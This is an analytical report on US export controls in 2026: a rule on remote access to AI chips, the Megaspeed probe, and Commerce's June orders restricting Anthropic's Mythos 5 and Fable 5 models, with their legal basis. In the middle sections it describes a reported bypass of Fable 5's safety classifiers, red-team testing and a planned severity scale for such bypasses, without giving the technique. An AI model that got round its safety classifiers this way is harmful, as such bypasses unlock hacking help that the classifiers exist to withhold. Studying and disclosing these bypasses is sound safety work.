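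For the most advanced chips, renting may also remain easier than buying. BIS starts from a presumption of denial if a company in China wants to import B200s, but if the same company wants to rent them in Malaysia, BIS considers the data center's application case by case. BIS says the rule aligns the treatment of remote access with that of shipments, but these review standards still differ. Reviewers could remove the difference in practice by refusing most of the data centers' applications.

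### Deadlines and existing tenants

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the 132-page rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later, without asking for comments first. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027. Some shipments already on their way get a 30-day grace period.

Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Johnson described the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but under the rule's summary the period applies to data centers with existing tenants. An operator must have the license by the deadline, so one that applies in good time may still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

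An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand or expects to replace its chips every few years, but it matters less to one that already has all the chips it needs and a single Chinese tenant paying for them.

In the rule, BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Wiley thinks the previous rules did not bar such access. Operators who relied on BIS's published advice have a good argument that renting was lawful, but it does not cover selling chips to a Chinese-owned data center or shipments that ended up in China.

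### Megaspeed

BIS released the rule during a dispute in Washington over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The same day, the Commerce and Justice Departments published details of their investigation of the company. They said it began in 2024, when they noticed "suspicious activity" and became concerned that chips might have gone to restricted destinations (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

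Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. US officials and Singapore law enforcement jointly inspected Megaspeed that June, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has been separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025.

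The other claims about Megaspeed are allegations. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed is also "suspected" of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. Megaspeed says it takes its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

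Accounts also differ on why Commerce stopped its own inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that emphasizes the lawyer's intervention, while EconoTimes says the Justice Department asked for the pause. The accounts can both be true, and an agency has good reason to step back when prosecutors take over a case, so the pause alone does not show that Nvidia got special treatment.

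If Megaspeed sent chips to China without a license, it broke rules already in force, and the new requirement for Singapore and Malaysia would mainly have given officials an earlier chance to stop the sale. If it only rented chips to Chinese companies, it may have done nothing illegal, which is the gap BIS has now tried to close.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as chief executive four days before the release, so the scandal may explain the timing. It is unlikely to explain the whole rule, because Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" and Morrison Foerster says companies had generally expected some of the changes.

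### A Commerce rule that others wrote

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed the work and written the text. Other departments often influence export rules, but it is odd for an agency to announce that it did not write its own rule.

The press release gives no reason. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the Megaspeed affair exposed divisions within the administration over the alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China. Two unconfirmed explanations would fit the wording: the White House may have thought Commerce too slow or too close to the industry, or BIS may have wanted companies to direct their complaints elsewhere.

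The statement does not obviously weaken the rule in law. Commerce issued the rule under its own statute, and BIS receives comments and decides on licenses. The practical problem is that BIS officials now have to explain and apply a complicated text that others drafted. Companies may also have trouble getting answers because Commerce has been emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026).

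### Finding violations

Bureaucracy Times raises questions about BIS's capacity to enforce the rule and the cost of compliance. Remote access is harder to police than smuggling in one important respect. An inspector can check for smuggling by visiting a data center, counting the chips and comparing the number with the sales records. To find out who has used the chips, the inspector needs customer contracts and usage logs, which the operator keeps, and has to trace tenants through resellers and parent companies in several countries.

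The Megaspeed investigation gives some idea of how long this can take. US officials had suspicions in 2024, got cooperation from Singapore and inspected the company in 2025, but had reported no charges by mid-November 2026. BIS can refuse a license on much weaker evidence than a criminal case needs. The rule will therefore work best when an honest operator applies before the chips arrive, and worst when an operator lies about its tenants or later takes on a Chinese tenant without telling anyone.

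The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to make up for this by threatening import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. It says it may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

BIS can more easily use its threats against companies, because it can target one operator and cut off that operator's supply of replacement parts and new chips. Carrying out a threat against a whole country would punish many firms that had followed the rules. To comply, foreign governments would also have to police transactions that their own laws may allow. Malaysia can prosecute a company for lying on a customs form, but it would need a different legal basis to stop that company from renting computers to a Chinese customer.

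## The June 2026 orders on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department created its first allowlist for an AI model through letters to Anthropic rather than a published rule. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign person could receive Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. On 26 June he exempted the organizations on a list called Annex A from the Mythos 5 requirement, and on 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models.

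### One model with two sets of safeguards

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June, with different safeguards for different users.

Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests.

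Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that search important software for flaws to fix. Glasswing began in April with an earlier model and 12 American technology and financial firms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined later. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 institutions in 15 countries, reportedly including Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom (SBS Star, *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*). That brought the total to about 200 members, the figure that *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) gives for early June.

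Mythos therefore had an allowlist before Commerce wrote one. Anthropic chose the members, many of them outside the United States, and consulted US officials about them.

The government also helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. No tester found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks, although the British institute made some progress towards one. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not rule one out.

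### What Lutnick demanded on 12 June

In a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Lutnick required the company to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), the requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil. The last category affected Anthropic's own staff. Some press reports described the models as restricted to US citizens, but a French engineer in San Francisco with a green card did not need a license, while a French colleague on a work visa did.

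Anthropic could apply for a license through BIS's usual online system, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it released the models without one. The requirement would last until BIS changed it in another letter. Applying for licenses might have been practical for a few dozen engineers, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick cited an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not say what those users might do with them. The essay also calls it odd that he cited a rule about a few named countries to restrict foreigners from all countries.

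Security may be one reason the restrictions were so broad. Anthropic already prohibited access from inside China, so an order covering only hostile countries would have added little, and an intelligence officer could have evaded it by opening an account through a front company in a friendly country. But the officer could also use a front company in the United States, and a rule based on nationality would not stop that unless Anthropic could check who was behind each account.

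### Why Anthropic switched both models off

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m. Americans could still legally use them, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic knew which organizations used Mythos 5, but each of them would have had to keep its foreign employees from using the model.

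Lutnick apparently intended the models to be taken down. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Lutnick phoned Amodei before sending the letter, at President Trump's direction. Amodei called back that night after realizing that the models would have to come down, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

The official is unnamed, but the account fits earlier reports that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays those reports and argues that officials wanted to use export controls to block Fable 5 for everyone. One official had said the model should stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which is a reason to keep it from American criminals as well as foreign spies.

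If this is right, the limit on foreigners served mainly to recall a product, and it worked because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The same letter would have much less effect on a developer that verified its users' nationality, which could keep serving Americans.

### The report from Amazon

The best-supported account of what prompted the letter begins with researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other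 companies.

It is less clear whether Amazon or the government approached the other first. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

Anthropic says the letter came after the government learned of Amazon's report. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also said a warning about a bypass led to the controls, and attributed it to a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, Lawfare reported.

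Accounts differ on what happened next. Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei called the risk minor and refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning and that Commerce gave it 90 minutes. Both accounts could be true if Amodei spent those 90 minutes disputing the finding. But Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in that time, so withdrawing the model was probably the only way to meet the deadline.

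### The suspected link to China

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published on 13 June, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. This came from one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Fortune instead described the report as a suspicion that the group had already used the bypass Amazon found. That would be more alarming, because an adversary would have been exploiting the flaw, but no evidence for it has become public. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the controls.

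The Washington Post then published a less dramatic version, which Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarizes. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had also given access to about 50 others and took several days to name them. Officials began to consider export controls and found that the additions included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China.

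Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that this company was the China-linked group. If so, nobody had broken in, because Anthropic had given the company access. Gizmodo also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. That is a reason for some caution, since the Post's story makes Amazon's warning look less decisive.

Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it to China. It earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The security concern was its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked, and officials did not threaten export controls at that point. People familiar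 with the matter told Wired that the dispute came first and Amazon's warning added to officials' concerns, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

The SK Telecom dispute would explain why Mythos 5 was restricted, which Amazon's report does not. Mythos 5 had no safeguards against hacking, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was not a reason to restrict it. The danger with Mythos 5 was that Anthropic might give it to the wrong organization. The way Lutnick later released the models fits this explanation, since Mythos 5 came back for a list of approved organizations and Fable 5 after a technical fix. But this is an inference from the order of events, and Lutnick's stated reason, diversion, applied to both models.

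Some observers suspected a motive other than safety. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and Transformer wrote that this history made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt the company. Sacks denied that the dispute and the orders were connected. The way the controls were issued did little to ease the suspicion. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

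### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said on 12 June that the minor flaws it had seen were all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because none can prevent every bypass.

Two weeks later, Anthropic had tested this more thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Axios, the cybersecurity experts who wrote to the administration agreed that other leading models had the same problem.

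Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government had run its own tests. The official said the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

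The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic showed that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 was available elsewhere. Officials worried about what else an attacker might get out of it, since Anthropic itself calls the underlying model the best in the world at cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of those special abilities, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That reported assessment is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were good in general but weak against this technique.

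On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the finding itself. It named the models it compared and said what they could do, while officials have described their tests only in general terms. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked to see the technical evaluations (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard and what would persuade it to lift the requirement.

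### Annex A

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days of the order, but the talks were deadlocked by 16 June. Lutnick sent his next letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, this time to Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who had been working through the technical questions with government specialists. He cited "significant progress" and said safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5.

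These partners were the organizations in Annex A. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The press obtained the letter but did not publish the names, so outsiders could not tell who had been left out or why.

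Many Glasswing members were evidently left off the allowlist, since about 200 firms had access to Mythos before the order. On 30 June Anthropic was still trying to restore access for other "domestic and international partners", which suggests that some of the missing members were American.

Lutnick exempted the Annex A organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Without the exemption for foreign employees, every bank or power company on the list would have had to sort its staff by nationality before using the model.

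This part also changed the law most for an American organization. A US company is not a foreign person, and Anthropic had never needed a license to let its American staff use Mythos 5 inside the United States. Legally, Annex A mattered only for the company's foreign employees and its offices abroad, but Anthropic treated it as the list of customers that could have Mythos 5.

The table shows who needed a license under the letters. Anthropic kept Fable 5 offline for everyone until 1 July, including those who did not need a license.

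| User and model | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| American at home, Fable 5 | No license | No license |
| Canadian in Toronto, Fable 5 | License | License |
| Indian engineer on a US work visa at an Annex A company, Mythos 5 | License | No license |
| The same engineer, Fable 5 | License | License |
| Indian engineer on a US work visa at an unlisted company, Mythos 5 | License | License |
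| Samsung Electronics in South Korea, Mythos 5 | License | License |
| Anthropic's own foreign employees, Mythos 5 | No release without a license | No license |
| Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fable 5 | No release without a license | License |

For four days, a foreign engineer at a company on the allowlist could use Mythos 5, the version of the model without hacking safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version with them. This makes more sense if Lutnick was deciding on two separate releases than if the aim was to keep hacking tools from individual foreigners. He could approve Mythos 5 by looking at a list of customers, but Fable 5 was for the public, so he had to be satisfied with its safeguards.

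Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios. A hospital company that built its security work around Mythos 5 could therefore lose access to it overnight. Approved data centers have more protection, at least on paper, because a committee decides under published criteria and BIS has given months of notice before withdrawing similar approvals.

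### The end of the controls

Fable 5 became available again after Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the technique revealed nothing special, users are having more harmless requests blocked for little added security.

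On 30 June Lutnick told Brown that the two models no longer needed a license. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he based this on a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risk and on promises from Anthropic. The company agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on the release of its current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Mythos or Fable. Commerce can restore the license requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July.

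Annex A had legal force for only four days, but Anthropic still did not choose Mythos 5 customers freely afterwards. It said it would continue to coordinate with the government on expanding access, as it had before 12 June. Anthropic now knows that a disagreement over a single customer or a single bypass can lead to orders like those issued in June.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed version of its commitments the same day:

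- It will give the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with other developers and the government on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

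Under these commitments, Anthropic initially decides which models are advanced enough and which bypasses are significant. Commerce could disagree about either, as it did in June.

To reduce such disagreements, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. Officials who thought the bypass enabled a cyberweapon would presumably have scored it much higher, so the scale will settle future disputes only if both sides also agree on who does the scoring.

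## Whether export law reaches access to an AI model

The Commerce Department withdrew its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models before any court had ruled on them, so it is unsettled whether it could lawfully impose them again. The hardest question is whether a company "exports" a model when it keeps the model on its own servers and lets a foreigner query it over the internet. BIS had advised since 2009 that this is generally not an export. The government has a better case for controlling a model's weights, and perhaps some of its more dangerous answers.

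### The two provisions in the letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports. BIS can do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

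Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Neither expands what counts as an export. The letter is lawful as applied to an ordinary foreign user only if the model is an item that the EAR cover and answering the user counts as exporting it. Lutnick also needed the power to apply the letter worldwide and had to follow any procedure the law required.

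### Is a model "technology"?

The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and they define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A jet engine blueprint is technology because an engineer needs it to build the engine.

A model's weights fit the rules best. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and BIS had already tried to control some closed weights as technology in the Diffusion Rule. Lutnick's letter went further by naming the models themselves. Mayer Brown objects that the letter does not identify any item that someone would need the models to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

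The government could instead call a model software, which the EAR plainly cover. But inside the United States, giving a foreigner software counts as an export only if the person receives source code rather than object code. If Mythos 5 were only object code, Commerce could stop Anthropic from sending a copy to Canada but not from giving one to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Commerce therefore needs to call the model "technology" to restrict access by foreigners in the United States.

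The Harvard Law Review essay describes the EAR's exception for published software as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. That argument looks weak because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but never published a copy of it, and offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations.

### Does answering a question release the model?

When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and only the question and the answer cross the border. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that treating an answer as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

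Commerce might reply that access allows distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to the model might amount to releasing it gradually.

The essay answers by comparing access to a model with access to object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who send far too few queries to copy the model. It is less persuasive for a laboratory that sends millions, but Commerce could address that by restricting bulk use.

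The government has a more promising argument about the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools that the EAR cover. Anthropic clearly releases an answer to whoever asked for it, so this argument doesn't depend on whether it has released the model.

The argument would justify restricting dangerous answers, though, not harmless ones such as a corrected spreadsheet. Rozenshtein writes that a ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, and the company and the government disagreed about that. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than their answers, and listed no controlled items that the answers might help someone build.

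| What Anthropic does | Is it an export under the existing rules? |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a server in Canada | Almost certainly |
| Lets an Indian engineer on a US work visa handle the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Gives a user in Toronto instructions for building a controlled hacking tool | Possibly, because of what the answer contains |
| Fixes a spreadsheet for the user in Toronto | Probably not |
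| Fixes a spreadsheet for the Indian engineer | Probably not |

The letter's legal basis is therefore strongest for its restrictions on Anthropic's own foreign staff, at least those who worked with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Over time, it could also make it very difficult for American AI companies to hire foreign talent.

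### BIS's advice on cloud computing

Companies across the industry have relied on BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which it took the position that using computers and software remotely is not an export. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026, after Lutnick sent his letter.

The government can argue that BIS was thinking of more ordinary programs, such as accounting software that gives a remote user a balance sheet. Mythos 5 may give that user a plan for breaking into a bank. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also explains that BIS's position applied only if the remote user did not receive code, a software license key or controlled technology. This condition helps the government by leaving room to control particular answers, but it does not support the idea that all access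 is an export.

BIS can depart from its advisory opinions, but courts normally expect an agency to explain why it is abandoning a position that people have relied on. Mayer Brown writes that the letter "appears to assume" the power to regulate remote access.

BIS did not declare remote use an export in its November rule either. The rule removed the control list's entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. Commerce can still send another letter about a model, because the military-intelligence provision covers any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. But developers no longer have a published rule specifying which weights need a license.

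### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

The House passed a bill to regulate remote access five months before the letter, by a vote of 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican and the bill's sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", as the Congressional Record shows. If he was right, Lutnick had no power in June to license access to a model.

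Other supporters were more careful. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, used the same word about ECRA in announcing the two senators' companion bill. Existing law might then already cover some remote access by implication, and the bill would only remove doubt. Courts also give limited weight to what today's legislators think an earlier Congress meant. The bill therefore does not prove that the law had a gap, though it is good evidence that lawmakers in both parties saw one.

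The debate was mostly about Chinese companies renting chips. But Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, also mentioned access to "tools designed for offensive cyber operations", which is close to what officials feared from Mythos 5.

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. Before controlling such use, the Secretary must determine that it "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

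Baumgartner told the House that the definition was limited to people from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text that passed has no such limit. It would cover the user in Toronto, and also the Indian engineer in San Francisco if Anthropic's servers were in another building. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would have had a much stronger case for his letter.

However, the bill would do little about the way he acted. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, but would not need their approval. Because this duty applies to regulations, Commerce might not have to tell the committees about a letter to a single company.

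The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

### A worldwide order based on a few countries

Even if access to a model is an export, Lutnick had to explain why a provision about a short list of countries let him restrict users in every country. Mayer Brown calls this use of the provision "without precedent".

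The government's best answer is that the provision is about diversion, and that a front company in a friendly country could have evaded a narrower order.

This reasoning has no obvious limit, because someone could divert almost any product through almost any country. The provision allows license requirements for "specific" exports, and Lutnick specified two products but no particular destinations or customers. His order even cut off a British government laboratory, which is an unlikely route to Russian or Chinese military intelligence. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

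ECRA's emerging-technology provision suits a worldwide order better, since it is not tied to particular countries. Its difficulty is procedural.

### Did other departments have to agree?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 why the controls had skipped an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but he said BIS does not need their formal sign-off for an is-informed letter, S&P Global reported. He also said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on "a phone call", a reference to the reported warning from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, does such assessments.

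Kessler is probably right about the military-intelligence provision, which lets BIS notify a company directly. The emerging-technology provision, Section 4817, instead requires Commerce to control technologies identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Commerce may impose those controls by writing to a single company, but the identification is supposed to come first.

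BIS asked for public comments in 2018 on AI as a possible emerging technology, so the government could say it had begun the process. It would still have to show that the departments later identified a technology that includes Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Kessler's testimony makes that doubtful. Lutnick therefore seems to have needed the emerging-technology provision to justify a worldwide order, and the military-intelligence provision to justify acting without the other departments.

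Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models.

### How much a court would defer

The government's position in court would be stronger than its reading of the word "export" suggests, because judges usually give officials wide discretion to decide what threatens national security. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal theory but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk. Anthropic would have trouble disputing this because it had itself limited Mythos 5 to organizations it chose.

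ECRA also protects Commerce from many lawsuits by exempting export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its sections on court review. People normally use the APA to challenge a federal agency's decision as arbitrary or badly explained. A company that thinks Commerce overreacted to a minor bypass may therefore be unable to make that argument in court.

A company can still argue that Commerce had no power to act. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a claim that the Commerce Secretary had plainly violated an earlier export control statute, even though that statute appeared to rule out court review. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. A court would probably accept the government's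 view of how dangerous Mythos 5 is, but it would have less reason to accept the government's view of what "export" means.

Anthropic's other dispute with the administration shows that courts' deference to the government has limits. Earlier in 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind those actions "slim". According to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing them and had no articulable reason to believe it would sabotage its model.

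Lin's ruling concerned a different statute, and the government was expected to contest it. Anthropic would also find it harder to prove retaliation in the June case, because officials had a specific technical report in front of them. Rozenshtein notes, however, that Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. A judge might take that as a sign of the administration's motives.

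### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the June letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June the company sued in the federal district court in Washington, describing the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

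Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its ECRA argument is the strongest because it concerns whether access is an export. To succeed under the APA, Legion has to overcome Commerce's exemption from that law.

Lutnick did not cite IEEPA, the statute behind most US economic sanctions. The Treasury Department has used IEEPA to ban some cloud services to Russia, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is an "even shakier" basis than the EAR for controlling access to a model. The existing emergency order on information technology was designed for imports, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

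IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the free exchange of ideas. Legion argues that it covers Fable 5 and its answers. ECRA bars Commerce from controlling exports that this exception protects, so the argument could help Legion even though Lutnick did not rely on IEEPA. But a court might not accept that a commercial AI service is informational material.

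A direct First Amendment challenge would have some precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged the EAR's limits on posting encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But Junger wanted to publish code as part of his teaching, while Legion wants to use a commercial service whose answers no person wrote. A court would have to decide whether users have a right to receive such answers. The government would reply that it was restricting a hacking tool for reasons unrelated to the ideas the tool expressed.

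The court has apparently not ruled on these questions, and it may never do so. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to cancel. Legion can answer that officials should not escape review by dropping an order once someone sues. Fable 5 also came back with conditions, as Steptoe points out, and Commerce kept the power to restore the requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises. But Legion would probably have to show a real chance that Commerce will cut off its access again.

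### Other options

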